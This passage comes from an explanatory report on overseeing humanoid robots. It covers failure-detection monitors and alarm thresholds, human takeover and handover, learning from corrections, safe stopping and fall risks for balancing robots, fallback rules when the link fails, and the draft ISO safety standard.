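Bhardwaj and colleagues compared all four types on 600 simulated runs of a robot arm, half of which failed. Each score below is the probability that a monitor rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

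| What the monitor checks | Score on all tasks | Score on tasks left out of training | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 0.88 | 0.67 | 7.3 ms |
| Spread of proposed actions | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.1 ms |
| Signals inside the policy, trained on failures too (*SAFE*) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.12 ms |
| Signals inside the policy, trained on successes only (progress) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 ms |
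| Second model watching video, trained on these tasks | 0.92 | Not tested | 550 ms |

Monitors that use internal signals did best overall and still worked on new tasks, where the image monitor lost most of its advantage over guessing. General-purpose humanoids often face new tasks, so this difference matters more than the small gaps in the first column. Without training on the tasks, the video model scored only 0.78.

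Results were less steady on a real arm. The progress monitor's score for judging individual moments ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where a spill is hard to see. When trained only on other tasks, it scored 0.84 on the beans. Each task had only 20 test runs, so a site shouldn't trust a published score for a single task. The tests also used arms fixed in place, whereas a humanoid can lose its balance, and detecting that needs separate sensors and software.

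### How many failures monitors catch, and how early

A monitor with a good score may still raise the alarm too late. Bhardwaj and colleagues set each monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of successful simulated runs, then counted how many failed runs it had flagged by different points in the run.

| Monitor | Flagged by halfway | By three-quarters | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 19% | 54% | 64% |
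| *SAFE*, adding up its scores over time | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| *SAFE*, using a network with memory | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Second model watching video, trained on these tasks | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The monitor that caught the most failures by the end still missed 23% of them, and it was among the slowest to raise an alarm. The best choice of monitor therefore depends on whether a late alarm is still useful, as it is when a robot has left a plate behind but not when it has dropped a glass.

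These figures include alarms that came after the robot had failed. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, counted only alarms raised no later than the moment of failure. They trained their monitor only on what happens before a failure. On real tasks seen in training, the monitor caught 48% of failures in time, averaged over settings that allow false alarms on 0 to 40% of successful runs. On a new real task it caught 26%. An alarm that went off at random would catch at most 20% on the same measure, so the monitor gave very little early warning on the new task.

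The monitor also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. Narrowing the options to three could help a supervisor choose between a retry and a takeover. But on the new real task, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate than always predicting the most common type.

### Setting the threshold for an alarm or a question

A monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. A badly chosen threshold produces too many false alarms or too many misses (*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, 2026). Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold from past runs.

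Suppose a site records 99 successful runs and notes the highest score in each. To limit false alarms to 10%, it sorts those scores from lowest to highest and calculates which one to use:

(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90

The 90th score becomes the threshold. A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of scoring above it and causing a false alarm. This holds whatever the monitor measures and however poor it is. The method limits only false alarms, so a poor monitor will still miss more failures.

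The *SAFE* version lets the threshold change during the task, since a score that is normal near the end may be alarming at the start. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps the threshold constant because a changing one doesn't suit tasks that vary a lot in length, such as clearing a table, where the number of plates changes every evening.

The same method can decide when a robot should ask a question. Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced this use in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), with a system called KnowNo. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence score, and the system keeps every step that scores above a threshold. If only one step is left, the robot does it, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

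Suppose someone tells the robot to "take the glass to the counter", and the table holds a wine glass, a water glass and a bowl. The model gives the wine glass a confidence of 0.55, the water glass 0.40 and the bowl 0.05. To set the threshold, the site has tested 99 earlier instructions with known answers, and in 90 of them the right answer had a confidence of at least 0.20. Keeping every option at or above 0.20 therefore keeps the right answer at least 90% of the time. Both glasses pass, so the robot asks which one to take. A site that wants fewer mistakes can demand 95%, which lowers the threshold and leads to more questions. KnowNo deals with unclear choices like this one, but it would not detect the glass slipping from the robot's fingers.

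Both uses depend on new situations resembling the recorded ones. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this in 14 simulated experiments. A standard conformal threshold kept to its false-alarm limit in 57–71% of the experiments on familiar tasks, and in at most 21% on new ones. They also tried a stricter method, which sets a limit on false alarms and a minimum for failures caught in time. It gave no threshold when it couldn't meet both requirements, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. When it did give one, both requirements were met on every familiar task, and the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of cases on new tasks. When the method gives no threshold, the site operator learns before work starts that the monitor isn't good enough. With either method, a site needs to record new runs and reset the threshold whenever the robot gets a new job or moves to another room.

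### How many alarms are real

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts at a task and fails in 5% of them. Its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of good runs. There are 50 failures, so the monitor gives 45 true alarms and misses 5. It also gives 95 false alarms, because there are 950 good runs. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.32

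The result changes with the robot's failure rate, even if the monitor stays the same:

| Attempts that fail | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 20 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8% |

As a robot fails less often, a smaller share of its alarms are real. This also explains why published figures can look better than a site's own. Podolinsky and colleagues report that at least 58–71% of their monitor's alarms should be real. But in some settings they allowed false alarms on up to half of the successful runs. With that many false alarms, their percentages are possible only if about 40% or more of all runs fail, and no site would keep a robot in service at that failure rate.

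The monitor in the example is also better than the ones Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. The best of those had a 77% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Over the same 1,000 attempts, it would produce about 38 true alarms, 48 false alarms and 12 misses.

False alarms take time and reduce trust. If each attempt takes a minute and one supervisor oversees ten robots, the monitor in the example raises 84 alarms an hour, 57 of them false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A supervisor who did the same here would respond to 32% of the alarms and deal with only about 14 of the 50 failures in the example. A real supervisor could do better by glancing at the camera first, but only if that takes no more than a few seconds.

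Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few failures. If the monitor raised false alarms on 1% of good runs instead of 10%, 83% of its alarms would be real. But stricter settings usually miss more failures, so a site may prefer two thresholds, a lower one at which the robot slows down or checks its own grasp without calling anyone, and a higher one at which it pauses and calls the supervisor. Adding a second monitor increases false alarms if either monitor can raise the alarm, as in *VLA-FAIL*. Two independent monitors that each raise false alarms on 5% of good runs would together raise them on almost 10%.

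### The handover, step by step

If an alarm goes off while the robot is lifting the wine glass at an angle, the robot should first freeze its hands, provided that is safe, while the whole-body controller keeps it balanced. A policy usually plans several movements ahead, so the software must also discard any that the robot has not yet made. Zhai and colleagues' system discards them as soon as a takeover signal arrives, then puts the robot on standby.

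Next, the pilot needs to know what has happened, so the screen should replay the last ten seconds or so, then show the live picture, the reason for the alarm and what the robot was about to do. This should help the pilot understand the situation faster, but the recent robot studies have not measured its effect.

The pilot's posture then has to match the robot's. If the robot's fingers are closed round the stem of a glass and the pilot's hand is open, switching directly to the pilot's control makes the robot open its hand and drop the glass. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "gesture jump". In tests on a two-armed robot with human-like hands, which was holding a drill or a bread clip, direct switching often made the robot drop the object or let go of the drill's trigger.

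Relative mapping, in which the robot copies only changes in the pilot's position, avoids most of the jump. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) gives a simple version:

finger command = robot's angle at takeover + (pilot's angle now − pilot's angle at takeover)

If the robot's finger is bent 60 degrees and the pilot's is bent 10, the first command is 60 + (10 − 10) = 60 degrees, so the robot's finger doesn't move. If the pilot then bends their finger 5 degrees more, the robot's finger moves to 65 degrees.

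Li and colleagues tested a similar formula. It cut the jump by 86% with the bread clip, but the fingers drifted out of line afterwards. When operators picked up small parts, it led to nine failed grasps in ten trials, compared with eight under direct control. The team's own method also copies changes but keeps the thumb and fingertips properly opposed. It cut the jump by 99.8%, had one failed grasp, and reduced the average time from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds. It was slightly worse than direct control at pulling the drill's trigger, succeeding in 8 of 10 trials rather than all 10. Only two operators took part.

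A pilot may have to match the pose of a humanoid's whole body before taking control. *ROVE* (2026) describes how researchers at the robot maker XPENG do this with the company's IRON humanoid. A supervisor pauses the policy, and the pilot looks through the robot's cameras and copies its pose as closely as possible. When the pilot is ready, the supervisor switches control to the pilot, and a filter smooths out any remaining difference between the two poses.

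Only one source of commands should control the robot after the switch, unless the system is designed to blend several. Zhai and colleagues' robots stay on standby until they are receiving the headset's signal, so control never passes to a pilot who isn't connected. The pilot should then confirm the takeover by saying so and making a small, harmless movement, such as turning the robot's wrist. If the robot doesn't follow, something is wrong with the connection or the mapping.

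The correction often starts badly. Even XPENG's skilled pilots hesitated, pulled the hand back or needed time to get used to the robot's position. A pilot should therefore move slowly at first and, if there is room, away from anything fragile. In this case, the best correction is to level the glass and put it back on the table.

Handing control back to the robot needs the same care. The pilot should leave the robot in a pose it normally starts movements from, with its hands empty if possible, and the supervisor should watch its next movement. *Recova* (2026) treats the work after a recovery as a new attempt, which is a good rule because the robot's old plan may no longer fit the scene.

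Small corrections may not need a full handover. Li and colleagues also offer a mode in which the policy keeps control and the pilot's arm movements nudge it. When the pilot holds still, the nudge fades to nothing. This saves time when the robot's hand is a few centimetres off, but it is unsuitable when the robot is doing the wrong task.

### Takeover times and the time left before harm

Researchers rarely publish takeover times for humanoids, and XPENG's team cuts the pause before each takeover out of its recordings. The best evidence comes from cars. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies, many of them of urgent situations, and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when asked to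 take over without urgency.

A humanoid's pilot will probably be slower. A driver is already sitting behind the wheel, while the pilot may have to put on a headset, watch the replay and match the robot's posture. The time left before harm is often much shorter:

| Situation | Time left |
|---|---|
| A glass falls from a counter 90 cm high | 0.4 seconds |
| A hand moving at 0.5 m/s is 30 cm from a glass | 0.6 seconds |
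| A robot walking at 1.4 m/s is 2 metres from a person | 1.4 seconds |
| A robot stands out of the way with empty hands | No limit |

In the first three cases, a person with a driver's average reaction time can't take over soon enough, so the robot has to slow down or stop by itself and the person sorts out the problem afterwards. A supervisor with several robots is slower still. In the earlier example of a ten-robot fleet, the average wait for help was two minutes, far longer than the takeover itself.

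Buyers should also check early-warning figures by asking for the warning time in seconds. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes at or before failure, and their monitor updates about every 0.4 seconds. An alarm one update before failure could leave enough time for an automatic pause but not for a human takeover.

### Turning corrections into training data

Corrections can also make the next takeover less likely. Good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them can make a small error and end up in a situation it can't handle. In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to address this. The policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches, and the team adds those actions to the training data and retrains the policy. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), which Michael Kelly and colleagues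 published in 2019, a person watches the robot and takes over when needed, and the corrections become the new training data.

Recent studies report large gains from this approach. *EgoSteer* (2026) used rounds of correction totalling 8.3 hours on four difficult tasks. *Recova* applied the approach to tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box, and *Pixel-UMI* (2026) to folding a box and hanging up a jacket. XPENG's team used three rounds of correction with its own learning method.

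| Study | Measure | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoSteer* | Success | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| *Recova* | Success | 23.8% | 77.5% |
| *Pixel-UMI* | Share of the task completed | 6.8% | 79.8% |
| *ROVE*, wiping a whiteboard | Success | 45.0% | 80.0% |
| *ROVE*, putting bread in a toaster | Success | 56.7% | 86.7% |

All these robots started with plenty of room to improve, and a robot that already succeeds 98% of the time will gain far less. Corrections still seem to be a better use of a pilot's time than more demonstrations. Li and colleagues gave one policy an hour of new demonstrations and others an hour of corrections, and they report that the policies trained on corrections did better by an average of 19%. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) also found higher success with corrections when the number of recordings was the same.

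The need for human control can also fall quickly. On one task in *Recova*, drawing a mahjong tile, a person took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later session with four workstations, human control took up 11% of the robots' combined time. By the fan-out formula, one person could handle at most nine such robots, which would leave almost no time for monitoring.

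However, copying every correction can make a humanoid perform worse. When XPENG's team trained its robot this way, using HG-DAgger, success on both tasks fell below that of a policy trained only on demonstrations, and the robot became hesitant. It had learned the pilots' awkward first movements after takeover. The company's own method instead estimates how much each movement helps and favours the useful ones. It also marks where the awkward phase ends, so that the policy doesn't learn those movements as part of a good recovery. Moving that mark back to the start of the takeover, with all else unchanged, lowered success from 65% to 50%, but with only 20 trials each, the difference could be due to chance.

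*BEE* (2026) also does more than copy people's corrections, by learning how consistently they correct each part of a movement. The robot stays close to corrections that people make consistently, such as always lowering the hand by the same amount, and has more freedom to find its own solution where corrections vary. The method reached 91.2% success on three real tasks, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other learning methods.

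Researchers disagree about how to use the part of a run before the takeover. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against treating the movements that led to the failure as good examples. Yet in *Pixel-UMI*, training on whole corrected runs gave 79.8% task completion, compared with 69.8% for the corrections alone. Both can be right, because usually only the last part before the takeover is bad. For runs that robots complete alone, Zhai and colleagues use software that keeps the parts that make progress or recover from an error and removes idle time and the movements that caused trouble. With corrections from pilots added, their robots reached 80–95% success on four tasks.

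*Agentic-Teacher* (2026) notes that collecting corrections still takes a lot of human time, because someone has to watch the robot and correct it in every round. *DeMaVLA* (2026) suggests using the intervention rate to judge when to stop. That works only if the site checks finished jobs, because the rate also falls when a supervisor stops noticing failures.

Retraining the policy changes the internal signals that many monitors use, and if it lowers the failure rate, a larger share of alarms will be false. The monitor therefore needs retraining and a new threshold after each policy update. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor trains in about seven seconds, and labelling a failed run costs about one cent, so most of the work is in collecting new runs.

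## Stopping and recovering a robot that has to balance

Some faults leave no time for a handover, so the robot has to stop. Pressing the emergency button on an industrial arm cuts the power, and brakes hold the joints in place. A humanoid stays standing only because its software keeps adjusting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall.

The fall can hurt people. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at this speed:

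√(3 × 9.81 m/s² × 1.7 m) ≈ 7 m/s, or 25 km/h

A real robot's knees would buckle, which would change the speed of the fall and make its direction harder to predict. Anyone standing closer to the robot than its height could be hit.

Ordinary machine safety assumes that a machine without power is harmless, but a balancing robot can fall when it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". The technology chief of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controls, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

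### The standard stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop.

| Category | What happens | Effect on a standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | It falls |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to a halt, then the power goes off | It halts, then falls |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to a halt and the power stays on | It stays up while its battery, sensors and balance software work |

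Safety engineers also distinguish emergency stops, which a person triggers, from protective stops, which a sensor usually triggers. For one industrial arm, Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists functions matching Categories 0 and 1 for the emergency stop, and Categories 0, 1 and 2 for the protective stop. Both emergency options end with the power off, so a humanoid can use an ordinary emergency stop safely only if it first gets into a position that needs no balancing, such as sitting.

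Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said at a trade show that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability", according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs.

### The four options and who can trigger them

| Option | What it depends on afterwards | Main danger | Who should trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze while balancing | Battery, sensors and balance software | A second fault can still make the robot fall | Anyone on site, the pilot or supervisor from a distance, or software |
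| Sit or kneel | Little or nothing, if the pose is stable without power | The movement takes time and clear space | A person on site, a remote person with a good view, or software after a long wait |
| Controlled fall | Nothing once the robot is down | It can still hit someone | Software only, because a person would be too slow |
| Power off | Nothing | An uncontrolled fall if the robot is standing | A person beside the robot, normally once it is sitting or lying down |

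Freezing is usually the best first response, and it has the most evidence behind it. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a test cell, 3 metres by 1.5 metres, in which a Unitree G1 carried a small cube between two stations. Light beams crossed the open side. If a person or the robot broke a beam, or someone pressed the emergency button, a safety controller sent a stop command over Wi-Fi and the robot's walking software brought it to a balanced halt. The robot stayed still until an operator cleared the cause and confirmed the restart on a screen.

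The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. Detection and communication brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. The standard for placing such beams assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second:

1.6 m/s × 1.1 s = 1.76 m

The beams therefore have to be at least 1.76 metres from the nearest point the robot can reach, which is more than the width of the cell. The standard adds a margin for how far a hand can reach through before the beams detect it. A robot walking towards the person needs even more distance, so a site that wants to save floor space has a strong reason to make its robot walk slowly.

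Speed also determines whether a robot can freeze at all. Engineers calculate its "capture point", the place on the floor where it would have to put its foot to come to rest. In a simple model, the distance from the robot's centre of mass to that point is:

distance = speed × √(height of the centre of mass / 9.81 m/s²)

If the robot's centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the ground and it walks at 1.4 metres a second, the capture point is about 42 centimetres ahead, so the robot has to take another step before it can stand still. At 0.2 metres a second the distance is 6 centimetres, and the capture point may already be under its foot. Ding and colleagues warn that a stop command takes longest to carry out when it arrives while one foot is in the air, and that braking too hard can push the robot over. A buyer should ask for the stopping time when the command arrives in mid-step, because the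 average will be shorter than this worst case.

Sitting or kneeling is better for a long wait, but getting into either position takes skill. HuMiT's pilot sat a G1 down successfully in only seven of ten attempts. A robot that freezes with a low battery still has to sit down before the battery runs out.

A controlled fall is for when the robot has already lost its balance. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a safety controller that makes the motors resist movement during an unavoidable fall, so that the robot goes down more gently than it would without power. This is a supplier's account of its own product. Even in a controlled fall, the robot can land on a person or object beneath it.

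Cutting the power to a standing robot should be the last resort, for example when its motors are crushing someone and it will not respond. Even then, a person beside the robot can judge the danger of the fall better than someone looking through its cameras. Rainbow Robotics' manual for its legged RBQ robot describes an emergency button in the app that cuts power to every motor. It also warns that the legs do not lock, so the robot can slide or roll on stairs and slopes. A remote control for a humanoid should make freezing the obvious choice and require a separate, deliberate action to cut the power. The site also needs its own emergency button.

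None of this makes freezing as dependable as an ordinary emergency stop. In a Siemens reference design for a conventional machine, the whole stopping system has an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, partly because it uses two monitored switches to cut the power. Ding and colleagues could apply the same methods to the beams and safety controller in their cell, but nobody has an equivalent figure for the G1's balance software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating.

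### Lessons from the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

The best-known public test of stopping and recovery was the June 2015 finals of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Robohub reports that 23 teams competed and that each robot carried its own power and had an hour for eight disaster-response tasks. The tasks included driving a car, opening a door, cutting a hole with a drill and climbing stairs. The organisers degraded the communication links for much of the time to imitate a real disaster.

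At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own explanations. Each of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. The paper attributes "a large fraction" of errors to operators but gives no percentage. The teams' reports were voluntary, and Atkeson, Babu and colleagues were competitors themselves.

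The team found no robot that fell because it was moving too fast. Hurrying caused trouble by making the operators careless, even though they had practised for months. Software mistakes also caused falls, including mistakes that long testing on copies of the course had missed.

Atkeson's own team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, was the only one to try every task without a fall or physical help from a person. Its robot, an Atlas built by Boston Dynamics, took four seconds per step, so the operators could pause it at almost any point. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe software that estimated any outside force on the robot and shifted the calculated capture point to account for it. If the corrected point came too close to the edge of the area under the feet, the robot dropped its planned arm movements and froze, with the balance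 software still running.

This twice saved the robot from falling in the finals. Once, its right forearm failed as the robot started to cut, wedging the drill into the wall and pushing the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and an operator then remotely moved it out of danger. Another time, the operators themselves noticed that a foot had landed across two concrete blocks. They stopped the robot, worked out a recovery and got it moving again.

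The IHMC team, which also used an Atlas, warned its operators with a beep that started when the capture point was about 2 centimetres off and became faster as the error grew. At 4 centimetres, the software stopped the arms. This safeguard prevented some falls, and the operators no longer had to check every arm movement several times for collisions.

IHMC also reported that its robot walked faster and fell less often once the operators stopped treating every fall as fatal. That attitude makes sense in a contest, where a fall means lost time and repairs. A site where the robot works near people can't accept falls in exchange for more relaxed pilots.

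The teams had planned poorly for losing contact with their robots. Atkeson's robot stood in front of the stairs for at least six minutes without a link, in a zone where the organisers had promised full communication. His team had not programmed it to do anything on its own if it lost contact. Another Carnegie Mellon robot, CHIMP, crashed the car after its link failed. Atkeson and colleagues thought it could easily have stopped the car by itself.

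### What to do when the link fails

A robot can detect a lost link with a watchdog, a timer that treats the link as lost if a regular message doesn't arrive in time. In the Siemens cell, the limit was at most 192 milliseconds. A robot walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover 27 centimetres in that time, before it started to stop. A shorter limit reduces this distance but causes more unnecessary stops when the Wi-Fi is slow. The cell had a single Wi-Fi access point, and a warehouse where robots move between several would probably need a longer limit.

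Ding and colleagues broke the link three times in each of four ways, including switching off the access point and stopping the safety controller. The G1 came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. That is a good result for a robot carrying a light cube on a flat floor, but 12 trials without a fall are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five.

Standing still is only the start, and what should follow depends on how much the robot can do without a person. These rules are a reasonable starting point:

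| Mode | First second | First minute | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct piloting | Discard the last command, finish the step and stand still without opening the hands | Announce the stop; put down any load if onboard software can do it | Sit or kneel if there is room, and wait for someone on site |
| Pilot-assist | Stop blending; finish a movement only if stopping halfway is more dangerous | Put down any load and clear the route, if the software can do both alone | Sit or kneel if there is room, and wait for someone on site |
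| Supervised autonomy | Continue the current movement if it is safe, but start no new task | Put down any load and go to an agreed waiting place | Wait there until a person can supervise again |

A directly piloted robot is the least able to act when it loses its pilot, because the pilot makes all the decisions about its task. It should have at least a few movements it can make on its own, such as lowering an object onto a surface it can already see. Without them, a robot holding a glass of wine can only stand and keep holding it.

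In pilot-assist, software can mistake a lost link for a pilot who is holding still. Suppose the software has 30% of the control authority and commands 0.40 metres a second. If it counts the missing pilot command as zero, the robot keeps creeping forward:

(0.7 × 0 m/s) + (0.3 × 0.40 m/s) = 0.12 m/s

If the robot keeps using the pilot's last command, it may not slow down at all. The watchdog therefore has to switch the blend off completely.

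Under supervised autonomy, the robot can often finish the job when its supervisor can't reach it, but it is then working unsupervised because the supervisor can't correct it. Finishing the delivery of an empty tote inside a fenced area may be acceptable if the site has approved it in advance. In a kitchen with guests, the robot should put down what it is holding and wait.

In every mode, the robot should stay stopped when the link comes back, because the pilot may have moved in the meantime and someone may be standing beside the robot trying to help. A person needs to look at the scene and then deliberately restart the robot.

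### The LEA fallback ladder on a staircase

In August 2026 Wybe Labs, a company in Norway and the United States, published a draft called *Levels of Earned Autonomy* (LEA), mainly about when a robot should be allowed to do a given job. It includes a fixed response to anything the robot can't handle. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, list the steps:

1. Secure any held objects.
2. Announce the robot's status.
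3. Withdraw to a safe position.
4. Notify the responsible person.
5. Wait for a human to intervene.

The steps are compulsory. If a robot gets out of trouble by luck without following them, that counts against its record. This is sensible because a lucky escape is weak evidence that the robot will recover next time. The proposal has no legal force, and public comments closed on 30 November.

Suppose a humanoid is carrying a bowl of hot soup down a staircase when its monitor warns that the next step may fail. There is no table to put the bowl on, so the robot can only hold it level, and gripping it tighter might spill the soup. Putting a lid on the bowl beforehand would do more to prevent a spill than any software.

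Announcing the stop is easy and useful. The robot can say that it has stopped, that it is carrying hot food, and that people should keep off the stairs below it.

Withdrawing is the weak point because the nearest safe position may be ten steps away, and the robot has just calculated that it may not manage even one. Atkeson's team found that stepping down was hardest for its Atlas robot because of limits in the ankles and knees. If the camera view is the problem, a slow step back up to a landing may be reasonable. If a leg motor or the balance software is failing, the robot should stay where it is.

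If the robot followed the list in order, it would notify someone only after trying to withdraw. On a staircase, it should send the message immediately, because help may take minutes to arrive. If the fault is a lost link, the message won't reach a remote supervisor, so the robot also needs a loud local alarm.

Waiting on the stairs is also risky, because the motors heat up, the battery runs down and the robot blocks the way. If the robot loses its balance or someone cuts the power, it falls down the stairs with the soup. A handrail could steady it, but both hands may be on the bowl. None of the robots at the 2015 finals used the stair railings, even when they had a hand free.

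The ladder of responses works much better for a robot carrying a tote in a wide aisle than for one on stairs. On stairs, the robot should announce and notify at the same time, and withdraw only if walking is still safe. It also needs a limit on how long it may stand before it tries something else, such as sitting on a step. It is easier to send the soup by lift or have a person carry it.

### Predicting a failed stop, falling and getting up

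A robot can also check in advance whether it could stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied a G1 that took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They gave it a fixed emergency movement to bring it upright with its arms in a set position. In simulation, they triggered this movement at thousands of points in the task and recorded whether the robot fell or hit something.

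The stop failed at about 29% of evenly sampled moments in the simulated task. When the team simulated only the stop, starting from positions recorded on the real robot, it failed about 35% of the time. Most failures happened while the robot was picking up or placing the object. Its legs were still, but its arms hit something as they moved to the set position, because the emergency movement did not account for the surroundings. Holding the arms where they are, as Atkeson's team did, avoids this problem. A site should therefore test stops both while the robot walks and while its hands are inside a shelf or cupboard.

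The team then trained a monitor to predict when it would be unsafe to stop the robot. On five new runs recorded on the real robot, it correctly identified 94% of the unsafe moments but only 70% of the safe ones. In simulation, a stricter setting raised detection of unsafe moments to over 99%, but correctly identified only 62% of the safe ones. If the robot stopped at every alarm, it would get much less work done.

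The monitor also missed more unsafe moments on floors with more grip than those it had trained on, detecting 75% instead of 89%. The robot's feet no longer slipped slightly as it braked, so its body tipped over them. New flooring is therefore a reason to test the stop again.

Sun and colleagues argue that detecting more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, a recognised level of industrial safety. Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later argued more cautiously that a learned monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide the evidence a certifier needs. The later view is sounder, because a detection score from simulation does not give the rate of dangerous failures per hour on a real site.

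If a fall can't be avoided, software can still influence how the robot lands. In 2002, Kiyoshi Fujiwara and colleagues published a method called "ukemi", after the way judo fighters break a fall. Later researchers have planned which parts of the robot should touch the ground, and in what order, to spread the impact. This work mostly aims to protect the robot. A robot that falls forwards onto its hands may protect its head but still crush a child in front of it, so a humanoid near people needs a method that accounts for where they are.

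Humanoid robots have become much better at getting up since 2015, when Atkeson's team considered the Atlas too top-heavy and its arms too weak to do it reliably. In 2025, Xialin He and colleagues trained a G1 to stand up from its back and from its front, including on slopes and snow. That solves part of the problem on open ground, but a robot lying across a stair or against a door frame has less room, and one with a broken arm may not be able to push itself up at all. MIT's Atlas broke a forearm in a fall at the 2015 finals and had to skip the drill task that day.

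A fallen robot in a workplace or home should stay down until a person has checked it. Someone may be trapped under it or reaching in to help, and its limbs can catch fingers as it rises. Whoever checks the robot should look for damage and clear the floor around it before letting it stand.

### What the draft international standard covers

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, reports that research has been slow to adopt the main safety standards. The standards also have a gap for balancing robots. The proposal in BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* explains that the driverless truck standard excludes these robots, the industrial robot standard does not address the risks of moving around, and the personal care robot standard does not apply in industry.

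The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing a standard to fill this gap, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance.

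In June 2026 the text was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun its consultation. No later stage appears to have been announced by early December. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, describes a three-year schedule that started in July 2025. On that schedule, publication would come around mid-2028, after a wider round of comments and voting.

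The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. It also excludes robots outside industrial settings, which it defines as workplaces the public can't freely enter.

| Mode | In a factory or warehouse | In a home or public shop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct piloting | Excluded if the pilot alone controls speed and direction | Excluded |
| Pilot-assist | Probably covered if software can change the speed or direction; probably excluded if it helps only with the hands | Excluded |
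| Supervised autonomy | Covered | Excluded |

The standard therefore covers a G1 working on its own but may not cover the same robot when a pilot walks it through a warehouse, even though it would land just as hard if it fell. It is unclear from ISO's published summary whether the standard still applies when a pilot takes over an autonomous robot for two minutes. A site operator would be wise to apply the same stopping requirements in all three modes.

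The draft refers readers to other standards for homes, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. A NEO in a family kitchen is therefore outside the draft's scope, whether or not 1X's staff are piloting it. The draft is the first part of the standard and covers only the robot, even in a factory. A second part will cover how a site fits the robot into its work, presumably including beams and buttons like those Siemens tested.

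China may set compulsory standards sooner. In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* ("China plans a standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots"), 周 and 张 (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua that the industry ministry is taking comments on plans for several such standards from 3 to 9 December. One would cover the mechanical safety of humanoids and another their electrical safety. The announcement doesn't cover how either standard would deal with a robot that falls when its power goes off.

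## Allowing remote access to homes and workplaces

Anyone who pilots a robot remotely, or takes it over after a failure, can see and hear its surroundings and move things there. In a home, the operator may see a child in pyjamas or a bank letter on the table, or hear an argument in the next room. The main case so far is 1X's NEO, because the company plans to have its own staff guide the robot in customers' homes.

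### How Expert Mode works

By default, NEO is meant to do the chores on its owner's list on its own. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely. The session gets the chore done and helps train NEO to do it.

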